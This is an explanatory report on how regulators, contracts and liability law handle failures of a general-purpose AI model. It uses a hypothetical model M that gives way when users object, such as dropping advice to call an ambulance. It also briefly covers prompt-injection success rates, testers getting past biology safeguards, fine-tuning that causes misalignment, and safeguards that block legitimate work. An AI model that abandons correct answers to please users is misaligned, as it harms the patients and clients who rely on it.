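The service can change even when the model version is fixed. The server faults of 2025 showed that answers can get worse without any retraining. Developers also run separate safety filters, and OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards after launch. Safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. *Behold Mythos!* reports Anthropic's warning that the precautions on Claude Fable 5 could reduce performance inappropriately. A hospital laboratory's question about a dangerous infection might trigger a safeguard meant to stop someone from spreading it.

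Developers usually don't disclose how they built a model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Fable 5 but did not disclose the model's number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes the training data only as diverse and filtered, partly to reduce personal information. A bank can't tell from such descriptions whether M was trained on news reports about the borrowers in the bank's test files.

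Detailed failure rates are also hard to find. OpenAI measures factual errors on conversations in which users had already reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the rates do not represent normal use. Hard cases are useful for seeing whether a model has improved, but a law firm deciding how many citations to check also needs the error rate in normal use.

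The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard produced by academic researchers, measures how much developers disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some criteria and added new companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group. In 2025, IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after people start using their models, which are the things a firm building a product on a model would most like to know.

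EU law requires model developers to give some documentation to firms that build on their models, and those firms can ask for more in their contracts. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises medical companies to consider terms covering notice of updates, control over model versions, audit rights, help with incidents and a plan for losing the supplier. A large hospital group might obtain these terms, but a small start-up will probably have to accept the standard ones, which tend to leave it responsible for checking the output.

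### A confidential file at the FDA

The FDA's August discussion paper contains an idea for getting more information to regulators without making it public. Under the agency's existing Device Master File programme, a supplier can describe a component or material to the FDA in confidence. A company that makes plastic for catheters, for example, can give the FDA its recipe without showing it to the catheter's manufacturer. The FDA asks whether developers could do something similar for general-purpose models. As Hall Render describes the proposal, it would work like this for M:

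1. M's developer voluntarily sends the FDA a file. It could cover M's architecture, the origin of its training data, supported uses, known failures, health benchmark results, performance for different groups of patients, safeguards, commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs.
2. The FDA keeps the file confidential.
3. The developer authorises the builder of the triage product to refer to the file.
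4. The builder cites the file in its own application, and the FDA's reviewers read the two together. The builder need not see the contents.
5. The FDA decides whether the triage product may go on sale. It makes no decision about M.

The file would not authorise anything, because M has no medical purpose of its own. The triage product's safety depends on its instructions, its users and where they use it, and M's developer controls none of these.

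If ten companies build devices on M, its developer could describe the model once in the file instead of answering ten sets of questions. Reviewers could also apply what they learned from one application to the next. If the developer disclosed that M tends to give way under pressure, they could ask all ten companies to test for it. The file would be one of the few places where someone could connect a fault in the base model with several products. It would help only in medicine, though, because a bank's supervisor would have no access to it.

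The builder would still lack some information about the model's weaknesses. A reviewer who reads about a weakness in the confidential file can ask the builder for another test, but might not be free to explain why. The builder might then pass the test without learning what else to watch for after launch.

Developers may also have little reason to take part. Filing would make M easier to sell to device companies, but those companies are probably a small part of a large developer's business. The file would list M's known failures in one place, and the developer would have to keep it current. Between 3 September and 17 November, OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card and three further cards or updates. An out-of-date file could give reviewers false confidence.

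According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model that may affect safety or effectiveness. The word "detect" suggests that manufacturers can't always rely on the supplier to tell them about changes.

The repeated benchmarks that the FDA suggests for monitoring could reveal such a change. The agency is considering what to require of the manufacturer in that case, from a note in its own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Authorisation might take longer than the notice that builders receive. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, although builders often know an approximate date much earlier. The FDA aims to review a 510(k)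 application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. If the triage product's builder learned of M's retirement only 60 days ahead and needed a new clearance, it might have to withdraw the product for a while.

A manufacturer could avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them, and which the FDA approves in advance. But Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify beforehand. The builder can promise to rerun its chest pain cases on M's successor, but it can't describe a model that the developer hasn't finished training.

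### When the developer sells the product itself

Developers increasingly sell directly to patients and professionals. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that users in the United States could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. In November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced improved clinical answers, agents that operate healthcare software, and plugins that connect other healthcare tools. The agents use GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, according to Pennic's *HLTH26* (2026). Anthropic has sold a version of Claude for financial services since 2025 and released a plugin for legal work in January 2026.

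With these products, the developer also builds the product, so it knows how the model was trained, writes the instructions and can see at least some of the failures. If the product is a medical device, the developer has to satisfy the FDA and can include information about the model in its own application. It also has less excuse for publishing only general scores, since it chose the users and the task.

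Agents that operate software need different tests from chatbots. HealthBench can show whether a model recommends the right drug, but not whether it enters the order in the right patient's record. The applications OpenAI names in its tests of office work include email, web browsing, project management and sales, which are very different from hospital software. A hospital would want tests of how the agent handles two patients with the same name, or a system that freezes halfway through an order.

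A score can also become a sales claim. Pennic's report has "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks" in its headline. A hospital should ask which cases were in the test, what counted as safe and who judged the answers.

Direct sales may also make other builders less willing to share information. The company behind M's triage product might hesitate to send its failed conversations to M's developer if the developer is about to launch a rival product. The developer might prefer to keep its best advice on medical use for its own team. Plugins also complicate the relationship, because another company's tool works inside the developer's product and a fault could start in either.

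### Why developers disclose so little

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Developers still give both reasons for withholding such details, and they add that they can't know how every customer will use a model.

The security argument is strong for some information, such as a full account of how testers got past the biology safeguards, which would help the next person who tried. But a developer can publish how often a defence fails without explaining how to defeat it. OpenAI does this for hidden instructions, which an attacker might place in a web page or email to take control of an agent. In tests with the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0%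 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing how often M gives in to a patient with chest pain would help an attacker even less.

Companies can fairly claim trade secrecy for their training methods and perhaps their choice of data, which are expensive to develop and which competitors could copy. They have a weaker case for hiding failure rates, because a rival couldn't work out how to build M from knowing that it invents one quotation in 500. Competition may still discourage a company from being the first to publish its failure rate, since customers could wrongly conclude that its product is worse than others.

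M's developer doesn't know what instructions the triage product contains or who its patients are, so it cannot calculate that product's failure rate. But it can test M on common kinds of work under several stated conditions and publish each result. OpenAI already does something close to this in its figures for unauthorised transactions with and without approval instructions. If M's developer had published similar figures for medical advice, with and without an instruction to reassure the patient, the builder of the triage product would have known the risk before writing such an instruction.

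## How does the EU AI Act divide oversight between the model and its uses?

The EU's AI Act places one set of duties on M's developer and another on the firms that turn M into products. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, oversees M, while national authorities oversee most of the products. In medicine and finance, these are usually the authorities that already regulate medical devices and banks. The American and British rules described so far apply to products, firms or professionals, and none assigns an authority to oversee M.

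In the Act's terms, M is a model, and the triage product is an AI system that contains one. The developer is the provider of the model, the product builder is the provider of the system, and the hospital is its deployer.

### What the developer owes

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring earlier models into compliance. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to product builders, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

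The authorities are entitled to more information than product builders are. They can request a file that includes the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Annex XII sets the minimum that product builders must receive. The list in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into and the developer's acceptable use policies. It also includes the number of parameters and the type and origin of the training data, which developers often keep from the public, but not test results or failure rates.

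Article 53 also requires, more broadly, that the documentation give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The builder of the triage product could argue that M's tendency to give way is a limitation the developer has to disclose. The developer might answer that it has already warned builders that M can make mistakes. The Act doesn't define how specific a warning must be, and it lets developers protect trade secrets.

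A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). Under Article 55, developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

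### Which products are high-risk

The Act's main duties for products apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that an outside body must assess under EU safety law, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use.

M's triage product is probably high-risk on both grounds, as a medical device and because Annex III lists emergency patient triage. The bank's memo assistant generally isn't high-risk, because Annex III covers the creditworthiness of natural persons and the memos are about companies. The same assistant would be high-risk if the bank used it to assess people for personal loans.

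Annex III also covers AI that helps a court research the law or apply it to the facts, but not AI that a private law firm uses for research. The same tool could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a lawyer in the case does, although an invented quotation could mislead both. The distinction makes some sense because a judge's decision binds people, while a lawyer's argument can be challenged by an opponent and a judge. However, they have no chance to challenge advice that a lawyer gives directly to a client.

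The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep automatic logs, write instructions, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider must also show that the system complies before selling it. An outside body normally checks a medical device like the triage product, but the provider of a personal-loan assistant can do this check itself.

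Deployers have duties too. Teichmann lists human oversight, staff training, monitoring and keeping logs for at least six months. A bank must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

These are mostly product-level checks, and they are harder to carry out when the product contains someone else's model. The European Commission's *Article 74* allows the authorities to demand full access to the data a provider used for training and testing. The triage product's builder can hand over its own test cases, but it never had the text the developer used to train M.

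### When a firm becomes the responsible provider

Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider without writing any software. For example, if a hospital buys a general chatbot and instructs it to triage patients, the hospital has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

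*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that the original provider in such cases must supply technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a chatbot company could probably avoid them with a sentence in its terms of use.

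The builder of M's triage product buys a model instead of a finished system, so it depends on a different paragraph of Article 25. That paragraph requires the builder and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply. Free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. The 2026 amendments also made breaches of these duties punishable by a fine. The paragraph doesn't set a minimum for what the developer must provide, so a small builder may still have to negotiate for information such as failure rates for medical advice.

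A firm that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new one, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only exceptionally. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm becomes a model provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. A firm that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes.

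Very few product builders will come close to this threshold. Suppose that M has 200 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The threshold, a third of that amount, is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning M once on 6,000 short answers, or about three million word fragments, would take roughly 4 × 10^18 operations, which is less than a four-millionth of the threshold.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to measure and gives small firms certainty, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on 6,000 wrong answers was enough to make GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with a check on whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. This would cover small changes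 that are dangerous, but more firms would have to investigate whether they had made one.

### Who supervises which product

The AI Office has sole responsibility for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended in July, also makes it the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines as well.

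The rule for companies that supply both model and product does not cover products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, or certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that national authorities should remain responsible where a sector has its own supervision.

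M's three product builders are independent of its developer, so national authorities would supervise their products anyway. The exceptions matter when the developer sells a product itself:

| Product built on M | High-risk? | Supervisor if another company builds it | Supervisor if M's developer builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage for patients | Yes | Device authority | Device authority |
| Assessment of people for loans | Yes | Financial supervisor | AI Office |
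| Credit memos on companies | Generally no | National authority | AI Office |
| Legal research for a court | Yes | Data protection or similar authority | Data protection or similar authority |
| Legal research for a law firm | Generally no | National authority | AI Office |
| General chatbot | Usually no | National authority | AI Office |

Oversight returns to sector regulators most completely in medicine, because the exception covers every medical device. But the AI Office would still oversee an AI scribe that isn't a medical device if M's developer made the scribe.

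The exception for finance covers only systems "provided by" financial institutions. If M's developer sells a loan-assessment product to a bank, the AI Office supervises the developer and the financial supervisor supervises the bank. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the exception as covering systems "used by" financial institutions. That reading would return the whole product to the financial supervisor, but the Act's wording favours the narrower one.

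In law, oversight returns to national authorities only for the courts' tools. The AI Office still oversees a law firm's tool from M's developer, but it has little to enforce because the high-risk duties don't apply. It could check whether the tool follows the Act's general rules, such as the ban on certain practices, but not whether it invents cases.

### The dates, and what happened to medical devices

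The original Act would have applied most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed those duties because technical standards were late and some countries hadn't set up their authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the amendments did not postpone the duties for models.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
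| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as personal credit assessment and tools for courts |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, including medical devices |

Medical devices stay on this timetable because they remain in Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. For products in Section B, the EU writes similar requirements into the product's own law. The European Parliament wanted to move every product law to Section B, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the final text moved only machinery.

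Makers of medical devices must therefore follow both device law and the AI Act. The Commission must adopt rules by August 2027 that remove duplicate requirements where device law already protects people at least as well, so the final list of duties is not yet known. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to Section B too, as part of a revision of device law.

The triage product is probably both a regulated device and a use listed in Annex III. Under the amendments, such a product goes through the assessment procedure for devices, but there is no express rule on which date applies to it. A cautious builder would prepare for December 2027.

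If the builder launches the product before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Replacing M with its successor might be such a change, since the new model could give different advice to the same patient, but this part of the amendments doesn't mention base models. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

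### From the hospital to the AI Office

Suppose it is late 2028 and the high-risk duties apply. A patient with chest pain insists it is indigestion, the triage product changes its assessment to agree, and the patient dies. The fault began in M, but information about it would have to pass through several organisations to reach the AI Office.

The hospital tells the product builder, which reports the death to the national device authority under device law. For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, so that manufacturers don't have to report each death twice. The builder's report concerns the triage product, but the product's technical documentation should show that it runs on M.

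If M is a systemic-risk model, its developer must also report serious incidents, which under the Act include deaths, to the AI Office. This could be the quickest route, but it works only if the developer hears about the death and its connection with M.

The hospital can complain to the device authority about the product. It can't take the case to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which accepts only complaints about systems that the office alone supervises.

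The builder can also complain to the Commission, which opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* on 31 July 2026. Product builders can use it to report a developer that breaks Articles 53 to 55. The builder must give its name, which it may be reluctant to do if its business depends on M. It must also allege a breach of the Act, and bad advice to a patient isn't one. Its best argument would probably be that the developer knew of M's tendency to give way and left it out of the documentation.

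To support the complaint, the builder could run the conversation on M alone. Hacker and Holweg suggest that it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation if the base model behaves well under standard test conditions. This inference is a sensible starting point, but it would mislead the authorities if most failures came from combining M with the builder's instruction to reassure patients, as in the earlier example.

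If the device authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about M, and it has made every appropriate effort to get that information, it can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must reply within 30 days with whatever information the Office considers relevant, and the authority must keep the reply confidential. This power concerns high-risk systems, so the authority probably can't use it for the triage product until the high-risk rules apply.

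The AI Office can then examine M itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation either to investigate systemic risks or to check whether the developer has complied with the Act, if the documents it supplied are not enough to tell.

The AI Office can get far more access to M than any product builder can. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lets the European Commission demand M's weights, source code and the same access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also appoint independent experts and make the developer turn off logging that would record what the experts test. With that access, the experts could try to trace the tendency to a stage of M's training, which a product builder can't do.

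If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, it can order temporary measures, such as keeping M off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It still needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

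None of these steps requires the AI Office to warn the bank or the law firm. If the developer retrained M, the bank and the law firm would have better products once they switched to the new version. Until then, they might keep using a model that the AI Office knew was faulty.

### Is a clinical or credit error a "systemic risk"?

The AI Office's powers to deal with M's fault depend partly on what counts as a systemic risk. The Act's definition has three main parts. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

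On a narrow reading, systemic risk excludes ordinary errors in triage or lending. Weak models also give in to patients and misread accounts, often more than strong ones do, so these errors are hardly specific to advanced capabilities. The voluntary code of practice that the largest developers use to show compliance supports this reading. It lists four systemic risks that they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon covers much the same risks. In addition, device authorities and financial supervisors already deal with errors in their sectors.

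The broad reading is based on the number of people affected. The rare flaw in the earlier example would produce about ten bad answers a month at one hospital, but 5,000 a month across 500 European hospitals of the same size. The Act's definition mentions public health and the spread of harm through the supply chain. The Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give harmful bias and discrimination as an example. Advanced capabilities are also part of why so many firms choose the same model.

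The narrow reading suits a single wrong memo or a fault in one hospital's product. The broad reading is at least arguable when a serious fault in M reaches hundreds of products, and it fits the Act's concern with harm that spreads. The broad reading is weakest on the word "specific", because a tendency to please users comes from how a developer trains a model, not from how capable the model is.

If the narrow reading prevails, the AI Office could still test how M responds to patients in order to check whether the developer's documentation describes M's limitations accurately. But the developer could then comply by correcting the documentation, without changing M.

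## Who is liable when the base model was at fault?

Suppose that M's tendency to abandon correct answers when users object causes three losses. A patient with chest pain tells the triage product that the pain must be indigestion, and the product withdraws its advice to call an ambulance. The patient survives a heart attack but has permanent damage. At the bank, an analyst wrongly objects that the memo on a healthy company is too generous. M rewrites the memo, the credit committee refuses the loan, and the company loses a €2 million order. At the law firm, the research tool correctly states that a client has two years to bring a claim. The lawyer insists that it is three, M changes the answer, and the client loses a claim worth €300,000.

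M made the same mistake each time, but only the patient has a reasonable chance of recovering money from M's developer. The company and the client suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage, and both European and American law restrict claims for it. The client can usually sue the law firm instead, but the company may have nobody to sue.

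### The patient's claim in the European Union

Under product liability law, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU has had such a law since 1985, though lawyers disputed whether it covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles that question for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, until a correction in May.)

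The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, final text before signature) defines software as a product. Its recitals say this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and they treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The builder of the triage product is therefore a manufacturer, and M is probably a component. If a defect in M made the triage product defective, the patient can sue M's developer as well as the builder. The hospital is not a manufacturer unless it sells the product or puts its own name on it, but the patient may have a separate negligence claim against it under national law.

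M's developer might argue that bad information harmed the patient, and the recitals exclude information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The comparison is fairly weak, because the recitals list AI systems as software and a newspaper doesn't adapt its advice to each reader. But no court has yet applied the new law to a chatbot's advice.

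A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how they are likely to use it. Patients often play down their symptoms, so a court could expect a triage product to cope with that. A warning to consult a doctor would not by itself make an unsafe product safe. The developer also could not excuse M's behaviour on the grounds that nobody had planned it.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them. The directive makes this easier by letting the court presume some of these facts:

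| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

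The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals give machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and the patient does not have to explain how M works. If the claim is plausible, the court can also order the developer to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A lawsuit might therefore uncover tests the product builder never saw, in which the developer measured M's tendency to give way.

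When several firms are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. A mistake by the hospital would not reduce what the manufacturers owe, but the patient's own fault could. The defendants would probably argue that the patient was at fault for insisting the symptoms were indigestion. That argument is weak because a triage product is meant to recognise dangers that patients miss.

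### How many countries are ready?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months left. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, which brings the total to at least four. The total may well be higher, because Reed Smith also expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to finish in the autumn. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

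If a country misses the deadline, the patient generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

A triage product that was already on sale stays under the old rules. But under the recitals, a substantial change to software counts as a new launch, so replacing M with its successor might bring the product under the new law.

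### Why the other two losses fall outside the directive

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, with exceptions for professional use. A patient who proves an injury can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages.

The company's claim fails because it isn't a natural person and because it lost only money. The law firm's client may be a natural person but also lost only money. Discrimination is not damage under the directive by itself either, so a sole trader could not claim merely because M treated an applicant's name as a sign of risk. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will also be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money.

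The results can look arbitrary. A patient who misses six months' work after a heart attack can recover the lost wages, but a worker who loses the same amount because M got an employment deadline wrong cannot. The usual justification is that financial losses tend to affect more people than injuries do. If the company fails after the bank refuses the loan, its employees, suppliers and landlord also lose money, and a developer could not estimate in advance how many people it might owe.

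Both can still use national law. The client has a contract with the law firm, which owes competent work whatever tool it used. The company has a harder case, because a bank is normally free to refuse a loan.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to prove fault-based claims they already had under national law. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act mainly sets duties and fines and does not give the company a right to compensation, and the 2022 proposal would not have created one either.

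### Negligence, defects and malpractice in the United States

American liability law varies by state. In most, the patient could try a negligence claim, a product liability claim, or both.

To prove **negligence**, the patient must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the injury as a result. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The patient might argue that a reasonable developer would have tested whether M backs down about dangerous symptoms, and retrained it if it did.

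The developer could not win simply by showing that its competitors skip such tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a court can already use voluntary AI standards to decide what reasonable care requires.

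**Product defect.** Some product claims do not require proof of carelessness, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. If M is a product, the component-parts doctrine applies. M's maker is liable if M was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating M into a finished product and the integration created the defect. A supplier is generally not liable just because a customer put a sound component to an unsuitable use.

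Courts applied that last rule in the 1990s to DuPont, which made the Teflon that another company, Vitek, used in jaw implants. The implants broke down inside patients, but Teflon was safe in many other uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. M's developer would want to be treated the same way. The comparison works if M is a sound general tool that the builder used badly, but it works less well if the fault is a tendency to abandon correct answers, because that is a weakness in almost any use.

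Under **professional malpractice** law, a doctor or lawyer is liable for falling below the standard of a competent member of the profession. The law firm's client has a good case on that point, because a competent lawyer would have looked up the deadline. The client must also show that the lost claim would have succeeded. The patient used the triage product without a nurse or doctor, so a claim against the hospital would concern how it chose and supervised the product.

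The **economic loss rule** generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses through negligence or product liability claims. Exceptions include claims by a lawyer's clients and by some people who rely on information supplied to guide their business decisions. The company fits neither exception, because M wrote the memo for the bank and the company never relied on it. The company could still sue the bank if the refusal broke another law, such as the ban on discrimination in lending.

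| Person or firm harmed | Claim against M's developer | Better defendant | What a successful claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | EU: good if M was defective; US: possible | Product builder, perhaps the hospital | Medical costs, lost wages, often pain and suffering |
| Company refused a loan | Very weak in both | Often nobody | Possibly lost profits, if the bank broke a duty |
| Law firm's client | Very weak in both | Law firm | The value of the lost claim |

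### What courts have decided so far

The closest American ruling on a model supplier's liability concerns a companion chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the Character A.I. app, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so the order did not decide whether either company caused the death.

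The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. It is hard to say whether M's fault would count as a matter of design or of ideas expressed, because the developer's training choices produced the tendency to give way, but the patient was harmed by the words of a particular answer.

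Garcia also alleged that Google had supplied a component of the app. The Florida court said that Google would not be a component maker just because the app used technology similar to what Google had already published. But the court let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and had supplied specialised computing services that the app needed. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) reported that Google denied creating or designing any part of the app.

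A developer that sells every customer the same access to M is less involved than Google allegedly was, so the patient would have a harder time showing that the developer took part in integrating M into the triage product. The patient would probably have to show that M itself was defective.

Garcia's case did not go to trial. Ramakrishnan notes that Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. The order therefore remains an early decision by one trial court, and other courts may follow or ignore it.

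On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and can reinforce delusions, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users and will keep improving them. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

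The alleged fault closely resembles M's, but the suits rely on consumer protection law, so much will depend on what OpenAI told the public. OpenAI also built ChatGPT itself, so neither these suits nor the dozens of private ones mentioned in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) are likely to establish when a developer is liable for a product that another company built on its model.

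### Ramakrishnan's proposals

Ramakrishnan wants courts to keep negligence as the main basis for AI liability but to change it in two ways.

Ramakrishnan's first change would widen developers' duty of care. Suppose a carelessly developed AI sales agent defrauds a customer. Under existing negligence law, the developer may not be liable because the customer lost only money. The customer can't sue the AI agent either, and so may have no remedy. Ramakrishnan would require developers to take reasonable care not to release models whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. Courts could also extend the duty to financial or emotional harm from a model that violates people's clear expectations of safety.

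The version based on crimes and intentional wrongs would do little for the company or the client, because an assistant's deference to a mistaken analyst or lawyer doesn't resemble fraud. The version based on safety expectations might help the client, but it raises the concern behind the economic loss rule, since M's ordinary errors could cause small financial losses to millions of people. Ramakrishnan limits that risk by confining the duty to serious or clear failures, but this also leaves most bad memos and research notes without a remedy.

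Under his other change, a jury could infer from a model's clear malfunction that the developer was careless, without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. This would help the patient, since withdrawing advice to call an ambulance because someone blames indigestion looks like a clear malfunction. It would also save the cost of hiring experts to reconstruct how the developer trained and tested M.

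Even a careful developer's model will sometimes fail badly if it answers millions of questions, so the inference could penalise a company that did everything reasonable. The weaker version partly answers this objection, because the jury may reject the inference if the developer shows what precautions it took. A more serious problem is that a malfunction in the triage product isn't enough to establish whether M or the builder's instructions caused it, so the inference works best when the developer also built the product.

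Ramakrishnan also objects that liability of any kind gives developers a reason not to run internal tests or publish the results, since those tests could become evidence in court. A malfunction rule might weaken that incentive a little, because a developer would be less protected by having no record of what it knew. He concludes that liability needs to come with regulation that lets the government or independent experts check the developers' work.

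Legislators have begun to change the rules too. California no longer lets defendants argue that they aren't responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. A bill in Congress, the AI-LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability.

### How contracts and insurance move the cost

The developer, the builder and the deployer can agree by contract who pays for a failure. These contracts usually favour the party with more bargaining power, which is often the developer.

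Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's policies of October 2025, for example, prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". If M's developer has a similar rule, the triage product probably breaks it, because patients read the advice with no professional involved. The developer could then blame the builder or refuse to share the cost. Either position would be less convincing in an EU court if the developer knew it was supplying a triage product for patients, because manufacturers are also responsible for uses they can reasonably foresee.

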